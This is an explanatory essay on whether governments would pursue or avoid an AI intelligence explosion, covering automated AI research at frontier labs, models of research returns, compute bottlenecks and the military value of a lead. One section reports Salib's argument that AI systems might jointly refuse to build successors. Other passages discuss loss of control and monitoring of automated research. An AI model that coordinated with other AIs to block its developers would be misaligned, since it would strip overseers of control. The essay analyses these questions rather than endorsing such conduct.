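# Would governments pursue or avoid an AI intelligence explosion?

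## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could a government decide about it?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress happen in months or less. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. It became a practical concern for governments in the mid-2020s, when frontier companies (those that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) began handing large parts of their own research to those models. A government might want an intelligence explosion for the power it could bring, or fear one because nobody might be able to control the result. It might also find that one had begun without any official deciding to start it.

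### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention that people need ever make.

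He added a condition, which some quotations of the passage omit, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it" under control. Yet he also wrote in 1965 that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. A series of ever smaller improvements would satisfy every step without producing an explosion, so his premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". Today's term for his machine is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

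### The modern version: many copies

The current argument assumes a less capable AI. It only has to do AI research about as well as today's researchers, not beat humans at everything. Its main advantage over them would be that many copies could work at once.

Those numbers arise because training a model takes far more compute (chips and computing time) than running it. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) puts the ratio at 100 to 1,000. A company that has just trained an automated researcher therefore already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it continuously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, estimates how large that workforce could be. If expert-level systems cost about as much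 to run as today's models, a single frontier company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The forecaster Tom Davidson told Transformer, for its article *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of people drive the biggest innovations. The article compares the change to replacing one family with a city the size of New York.

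The enlarged workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Experts disagree about whether this loop would keep accelerating or fade. At a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau.

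This debate uses three overlapping terms. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, with little or no human work. (CSET uses "AI R&D automation" more broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up this work, which would include an engineer using a coding assistant.) Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It says that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable.

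An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is defined by the pace of progress. A company could automate all its research and still progress slowly because it lacked chips. Progress could also speed up considerably while people still chose the research directions, which is roughly what Anthropic expects. How large a speed-up counts as an intelligence explosion is partly a matter of convention. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, asked about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

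### Software, chip design and chip production

Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can contribute to its own improvement: better software, better chips, and more chips.

In the software channel, AI finds better algorithms, training data, code and ways of organising research. This loop is fast because an improved model can start work on its successor almost at once, using the chips the company already has. Most current writing about an intelligence explosion, including Chan and colleagues' paper, focuses on this channel.

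In the chip-design channel, AI designs better processors, which then run AI faster or more cheaply. Engineers have already used computers to design computers for decades, but a better design has no effect until a factory makes the chip. In the third channel, chip production, AI helps make more chips by improving factories or speeding up the construction of new ones. Both hardware channels typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

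One difference for a government is that it may get less warning of a software loop than of an expansion that requires new factories. Factories take years to build, and outsiders can see the construction. A software loop could run inside an existing data centre, and companies use their new models internally before releasing them, so a good deal of automation could happen without anyone outside the company knowing.

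### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that frontier companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

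The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human at all. At the level just below AL5, where AI "leads" the work, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level at which AI collaborates, and none had reached AL5. To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's own product graded its role. The result also doesn't measure how fast AI improves, only who does the work.

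Code output is a cruder measure. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

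AI is less advanced at the parts of research other than writing code. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

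People are still better than AI models at picking problems. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the April 2026 model's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. But in a control set of 127 moments where the human had made a strong choice, models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

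OpenAI and Google describe similarly wide use of AI in their research but give few numbers. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was making AI itself improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that on well-defined tasks Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of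 the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The website Globaia adds, from the same assessment, that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Doubling the pace of research is a large change for a field, but well short of an explosion. A year's progress would then take six months. Fitting three years of progress into three months would require a twelvefold speed-up.

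### The choices open to a government

All of this work happens inside private companies. Chan and colleagues point out that frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Those were state projects, and a president could start or end them. Here a government has to decide what to do about something that others are already building. Its options are roughly these:

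- It could run a project itself, in a state laboratory with state-controlled compute, where officials would decide when AI takes over the research.
- It could fund or shield the companies that do the work. Funding might mean contracts, or help with land and electricity; shielding might mean protection from regulation, lawsuits or foreign spies.
- It could permit the work. This is the default, and it requires no decision at all.
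- It could pace it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI progress goes, without stopping it.
- It could forbid it, through a moratorium: an agreed or legislated halt to a kind of AI development.
- It could try to stop rivals, by treaty, by denying them chips, or by threats and sabotage.

Pacing is the least familiar of these. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government might cap how much capabilities can rise in a given period, or require robust monitoring before a company scales up its automated research. Companies have begun to propose their own versions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand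 and monitor its AI had reached a set milestone. The scheme is voluntary, but a state could write something like it into law.

Governments can combine these options, and a state that holds back its own companies has a reason to want its rivals held back too. Much of the strategic argument depends on what an explosion might lead to. It might give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. It might also lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems. Rival states also face a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. A government in that position may speed up even if it would prefer that everyone slow down.

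A government needs to know what is happening in automated AI research to choose anything other than the default, and governments know rather little about it. CSET says the public evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### What counts as deliberate pursuit

A government can want strong AI without wanting an intelligence explosion. When OpenAI announced Stargate, its $500 billion investment plan, in January 2025, President Trump promised emergency declarations to help get data centres built, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. His promise shows support for strong AI, but on its own it is not evidence that he wanted AI systems to take over AI research.

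Deliberate pursuit takes more than that. Officials would have to believe that automated AI research could set off a runaway speed-up, and either want the speed-up or accept it to get something else they want. They would also have to act on that belief by committing money, compute or legal authority to cause the speed-up, or by removing a restraint so that it could continue. As a rough test, a government is not pursuing an explosion if it would behave the same way when it expected AI progress to stay steady.

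A government that starts an explosion because it fears a rival will start one first has still made a deliberate choice. Allowing an explosion is harder to classify. On this definition, a state that understands the risk and does nothing has drifted, because none of its acts aims at an explosion. That label fits less well if the state has a workable way to stop and rejects it because it likes where things are going.

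That leaves three possible answers to whether governments would pursue or avoid an intelligence explosion. They may pursue one because the lead it could give them is too valuable to leave to someone else. They may avoid one because rulers who lose control of superintelligence would lose power along with everyone else. Or one may happen regardless, as companies automate their research one task at a time for commercial reasons and governments find out late. Even evaluators with inside access can be months behind. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

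## Is an intelligence explosion unavoidable once AI can do AI research?

The claim that an intelligence explosion is unavoidable rests on three others. The technical claim is that once AI does AI research, it will produce runaway feedback. The behavioural claim is that somebody will start this process, and the claim about power is that nobody could stop it. The technical claim could be true and the behavioural one false if every company able to start a runaway process decided against it. Or everyone might rush to automate research and find that progress slows anyway because the good ideas have run out. Whether anybody could stop an explosion depends on the means of enforcement, but that question only arises if the technical and behavioural claims both hold.

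### How the feedback could speed itself up

As the automated workforce grows, further improvements also get harder to find, and the technical dispute is mostly about which of these effects wins.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone, two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the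 one before, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

The tipping point comes where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Researchers usually express this with a number called r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If S is software quality and R is all the research effort spent so far, the model has two parts:

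- S grows in proportion to R^r.
- The speed of research, meaning how fast R grows, is proportional to S.

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a month:

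| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Progress would still be fast even if the acceleration fades. At r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. The improvement would also start from AI that can already do all AI research.

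However, if r is only just above 1, software has to improve a lot before progress speeds up dramatically. At r = 1.2, software has to double about 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before progress is ten times as fast as at the start. At r = 1.9, seven doublings are enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models use roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. That leaves about 17 doublings before they match human efficiency, and the brain is probably well short of the limit. So a millionfold improvement isn't obviously out of reach, but r must eventually drop below 1, and nobody knows how much software would improve before it does.

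### Where the estimates of r come from

If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Forethought uses a median efficiency gain of 28% a year for computer algorithms in general. For research effort, it uses the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, which Forethought tells readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

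The better estimates come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, it found a central value of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they mostly leave out new capabilities. Forethought raises them by up to a factor of two for each omission, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These corrections are judgements,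 they are about as large as the measurements themselves, and the final range includes 1.

Newer estimates haven't settled the question. Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill call the debate's data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". They measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a subfield, which misses useful work done in neighboring fields. Their estimates also measure how efficiently a company can train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the company can run one.

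Chan and colleagues use these central values to calculate how full automation would change the pace of progress if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared. They start from the current pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

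The 76% is smaller than the simple formula gives for the same r, because the calculation includes a second parameter, λ, for how output rises with the number of researchers working at once. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, so doubling the researchers multiplies output by about 2.6. This value is generous, since growth economists normally assume λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. This small difference suggests the result depends much more on r being above 1 than on the other details.

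*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that software feedback would accelerate progress at "roughly even", which seems about right given the quality of the evidence. Chan and colleagues think gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite a set of economic models by two METR researchers and seven other economists (METR, 2026).

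### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

An automated researcher with a new idea still has to test it, and tests use chips. If a company had a million times as many researchers and the same hardware, most of them would be waiting for chips to run their tests.

How much a compute bottleneck matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the objection using a standard economic formula, in which a parameter called ρ describes how easily one input substitutes for another. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input limits what the other can do. If compute and labour also carry equal weight, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 but only 2 at ρ = −1. A twofold limit would rule out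 an explosion, but a thirtyfold limit offers little reassurance because it would still allow a year of software progress in 12 days. Epoch AI, which has pressed this objection, says it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. In the baseline version of their model, it can. In a second version, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it can't, and a software-only intelligence explosion doesn't happen.

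A lot depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. There is some evidence that they can, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute and fairly small ones at low levels, so a researcher limited to small tests might have passed it over. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets companies train larger frontier models, so it doesn't help if experiments must grow along with frontier models.

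The assumption of fixed hardware is also artificial. It isolates the software feedback for study, but companies keep buying chips, so an explosion that would stall on today's hardware might continue on next year's.

### Work that AI can't do

Some parts of research may be hard to automate, and those parts would limit its overall speed. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly and every researcher moved onto that tenth.

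Judgement about what to work on is the part of AI research usually expected to be hard to automate. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was recognising a good idea, since generating lots of them is easy. Anthropic's tests of Claude's research judgement suggest that this gap hadn't closed by 2026.

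Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough produces an explosion, even if tasks that are hard to automate create bottlenecks. But nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or for how long.

Only two of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 named compute as a constraint. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff may be more confident because they have seen earlier objections fail first-hand, but also because their employers need to impress investors. Career concerns may make academics more cautious, since several said that talk of an explosion could hurt a career.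 The study invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the fullest sceptical arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't produced the strong evidence it needs, though he doesn't try to prove that an explosion is impossible. His reasons for doubt include bottlenecks, physical limits and diminishing returns. Computer chips are the standard example of diminishing returns. Economists have found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

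The chip example is weaker than it looks, though. Ideas got much harder to find, but chips improved so quickly that the returns to research stayed high. Forethought puts the historical r at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the type of chip used in AI. Those figures may be too high, partly because they count spending on equipment as well as researchers. Still, they show that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays above 1.

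Thorstad also argues that intelligence may not grow exponentially even if computing resources do, an objection that is harder to answer with the r model. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in areas such as computer chess and weather forecasting. Ord (2026) offers a partial reply in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs improve linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. There may be no fact about which scale is right.

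That weakens Thorstad's point, but it also weakens many confident claims about intelligence "exploding", since the same progress can look explosive on one scale and ordinary on another. The best response is probably to focus more on what AI systems can do and how soon, and less on the shape of the curve. On those questions, the evidence has shifted against the sceptics since 2024, because AI systems now do a good share of AI research. The evidence on returns to research has changed much less.

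### Does the curve ever go vertical?

Ord also criticizes the r model for treating improvement as continuous, as if every small gain instantly helped to produce the next. A company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can contribute to further improvement. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

In the r model, which is continuous, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If improvement instead comes in steps of fixed length, capability stays finite, because only a limited number of steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For instance, if the rate of improvement grows with the square of capability, the continuous model reaches infinity, while the stepwise version grows doubly exponentially, which is extremely fast but still finite at every date.

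The curve goes vertical only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. But if the generation times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their sum would have no limit and the curve would never go vertical.

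Ord thinks the time needed for each round of AI improvement is very unlikely to get arbitrarily short. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Improving pretraining, the long first phase of training a model, takes months. Developing a successor to the current technology for printing chips would take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up from an exponential at human speed to a much faster one at machine speed, continue at that rate for a while, and then level off.

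Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the loop. If a company made training thirty times more efficient, it could finish its training runs in a third of the time and still build models with the equivalent of ten times the compute. Repeating this would keep shortening the runs. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such methods can go.

Whether growth ever becomes infinite makes little practical difference to a government. Ord says that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers. His results matter more for predicting an explosion. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a vertical climb, but it's also consistent with a curve that never becomes vertical. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a runaway process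 unless we already know the form of the underlying relationship. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would at least provide useful evidence.

The r model may also not describe an *intelligence* explosion at all. In its usual form, it describes the same kind of worker becoming cheaper to run, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) had earlier distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would make the real process faster than the model suggests. But unlimited cheap labour might do little for subjects where no program can check the answers automatically, since much recent progress has depended on that kind of checking.

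### Will somebody set it going?

All these calculations assume that people will keep providing what the process needs. Forethought says its analysis describes what happens "by default", if companies follow their short-term interests and no social response slows them down.

One reason to think an intelligence explosion is unavoidable is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt to it. A careful version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Under that conjecture, if superintelligence is possible, somebody will eventually build it.

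Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that there will be an intelligence explosion. It is about which capabilities people eventually get, and an intelligence explosion also requires that they get them quickly. Superintelligence would satisfy the conjecture whether it arrived after eighteen months or after sixty years of cautious work. The conjecture also doesn't specify who builds a technology first or what safeguards exist by then, both of which a government might hope to influence.

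A more worrying argument is that automated research would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, so each company has a reason to pursue it whatever it thinks of the overall result. One professor told Field and colleagues that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". But competition only creates pressure, so determinists must also claim that no group of actors will ever resist it.

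In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond human level, and then to AI far beyond it, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. Defeaters can also be motivational, since people able to cause an explosion may choose not to, or may actively prevent others from doing so.

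Chalmers also reported discussing this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The consensus was that the American government wouldn't try to prevent advanced AI, because that would raise the chance of a foreign power getting it first. A motivational defeater has to stop every relevant actor, or at least enough of them that the rest can't succeed alone.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered the determinists in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people have often held back from technologies that looked valuable. She also questioned whether the incentive to race is as strong as people assume, since there is little to gain from being first to build a technology that is likely to kill its builder. A delay of a few years by some of the leading developers could be worthwhile, even without a permanent worldwide ban.

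Grace shows that slowing down is possible, but her argument about incentives works only on people who share her view of the danger. A leader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and that the winner will dominate the century, faces different incentives. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many actors can start an explosion. Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others. With five actors, the number of companies that Field and colleagues classed as frontier, the chance that all of them hold back is 59%. With fifty, it is about 0.5%. Real actors influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why determinism becomes more convincing as the technology gets cheaper and spreads, and why restraint is most feasible while few companies have enough compute.

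### Would the AI systems themselves refuse?

AI systems might also be unwilling to build more capable successors. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would have the same reason to fear a smarter successor that people have. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable AI and gives it a copy of that goal. If the goal rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the new system would be a stronger competitor for the same steel. The first AI could avoid this only by solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that a more capable system pursues the goals its maker intended.

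Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. He thinks roughly human-level intelligence is more than enough to recognise the danger, while alignment is hard even for people. So he predicts that AI progress would level off for a time at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people in refusing to pursue self-improvement.

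That last condition is demanding, because at present companies decide whether to train a successor, and they use AI systems to do the work. Claude has helped Anthropic build later models, despite any reluctance it may have. A company could also try to train reluctance away. The argument also requires AI systems to have goals for which it matters whether a particular copy survives to pursue them, and many systems may not have such goals. Salib's argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would automatically seek to improve itself, but it gives a government little reason to expect a pause. If AI systems blocked their developers from training a successor, people would already have lost a good deal of control.

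### The decisions a fast explosion would still need

"The actions leading up to an SIE would all be human choices," Forethought says, using its abbreviation for a software intelligence explosion. Even a fast one would need people to make a number of decisions, or to hand them over to AI:

- **Allotting compute.** The chips that run automated researchers could be serving paying customers instead. This trade-off came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and one former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.
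- **Approving training runs.** The largest can take three months or more and occupy whole data centres.
- **Using the gains.** When training gets more efficient, a company can build a stronger model, finish sooner or save money.
- **Deploying each new model inside the company.** Somebody has to give it access to the code and the computers used for research.
- **Reducing human review.** As long as a person has to approve each experiment, that person limits the speed of the loop.
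- **Paying for it.** A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year.

If each new generation of models needed a three-month training run, five or six runs could fit one after another into the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. A company, or a government with the necessary authority, could choose to wait before each one. But a company might get much of its improvement from smaller changes between the big runs, which don't require a formal decision. The time for each decision would also shrink, since software quality doubles in about two weeks by the ninth doubling in that calculation. Managers who can't keep up may let AI systems decide when to start the next run, in which case the important human choice would be the earlier decision to give up that authority.

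Forethought raises the possibility that people would respond to AI progress as governments responded to COVID-19, imposing restrictions as infections rose and dropping them as infections fell. If people put up barriers whenever progress seemed too fast and removed them whenever it seemed too slow, growth might stay close to a steady exponential, even though the r model makes that outcome look very unlikely.

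## What would a government stand to gain or lose?

The main gain for a government from an intelligence explosion could be power over other governments. It could also gain a much larger economy and better medicine, though slower AI progress would probably bring those eventually. But it risks war, loss of control and its own fall, and reaching an intelligence explosion first wouldn't protect it from any of these.

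### How a few months could become years

In 2011 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, explained why a small lead might matter so much. They expected AI to greatly speed up the invention of every kind of technology, so a rival only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. They expected a smaller effect from drones and similar weapons, which they didn't think would upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

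Suppose a rival is three months behind and an explosion makes progress ten times faster. By the time the rival starts its own explosion, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, but if both now move at the same speed, the gap stays at 30 months. The same calculation for other leads and speeds gives these gaps, measured in progress at the old pace:

| Speed of progress | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 1 year behind | Rival 2 years behind |
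|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 times faster | 2.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 100 times faster | 25 years | 100 years | 200 years |

The top row is closest to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. The gap would shrink if the leader ran out of easy improvements while its rival was still speeding up, so the leader might have only a limited time to use its lead.

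Shulman and Armstrong compare this with the early nuclear age. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so there were gaps of several years even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project. If progress were ten times faster than normal, a four-year gap would equal 40 years of progress at the normal pace.

A gap that large might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough for complete world domination. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence might provide a first-mover advantage: a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems, or growth so fast that it changes the distribution of power. It also repeats a comparison with the conquistadors and the Aztecs, which readers of Bostrom's book had already argued over in Katja Grace's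 online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A few hundred Spaniards did defeat two empires, but with help from local rebels and from diseases to which the population had no immunity.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional, since a billion-dollar project that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Frontier companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, which weakens his example, but he is still right that the military argument depends on an explosion rather than steady progress in AI.

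### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known argument that the United States must have such a lead. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work, after OpenAI fired him. He therefore had a financial interest in the subject.

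*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The table above gives some support to the estimate of one to three years, since two years of progress at ten times the normal pace would equal 20 years of normal progress. But a three-month lead would match the Gulf War gap only if military technology advanced at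 about a hundred times the normal pace.

Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Instead of being nationalised, the companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture that works with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Aschenbrenner argues that only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that no company head should have sole command of something so powerful. He also doubts that competing companies would slow down for safety when it mattered.

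A lead is also central to his view of safety. A government with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of the explosion to check its systems and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably feel unable to stop at all.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction of what the government will do, whether or not anyone likes it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach judged Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser controls on chip exports, for instance, don't fit the security response he expected.

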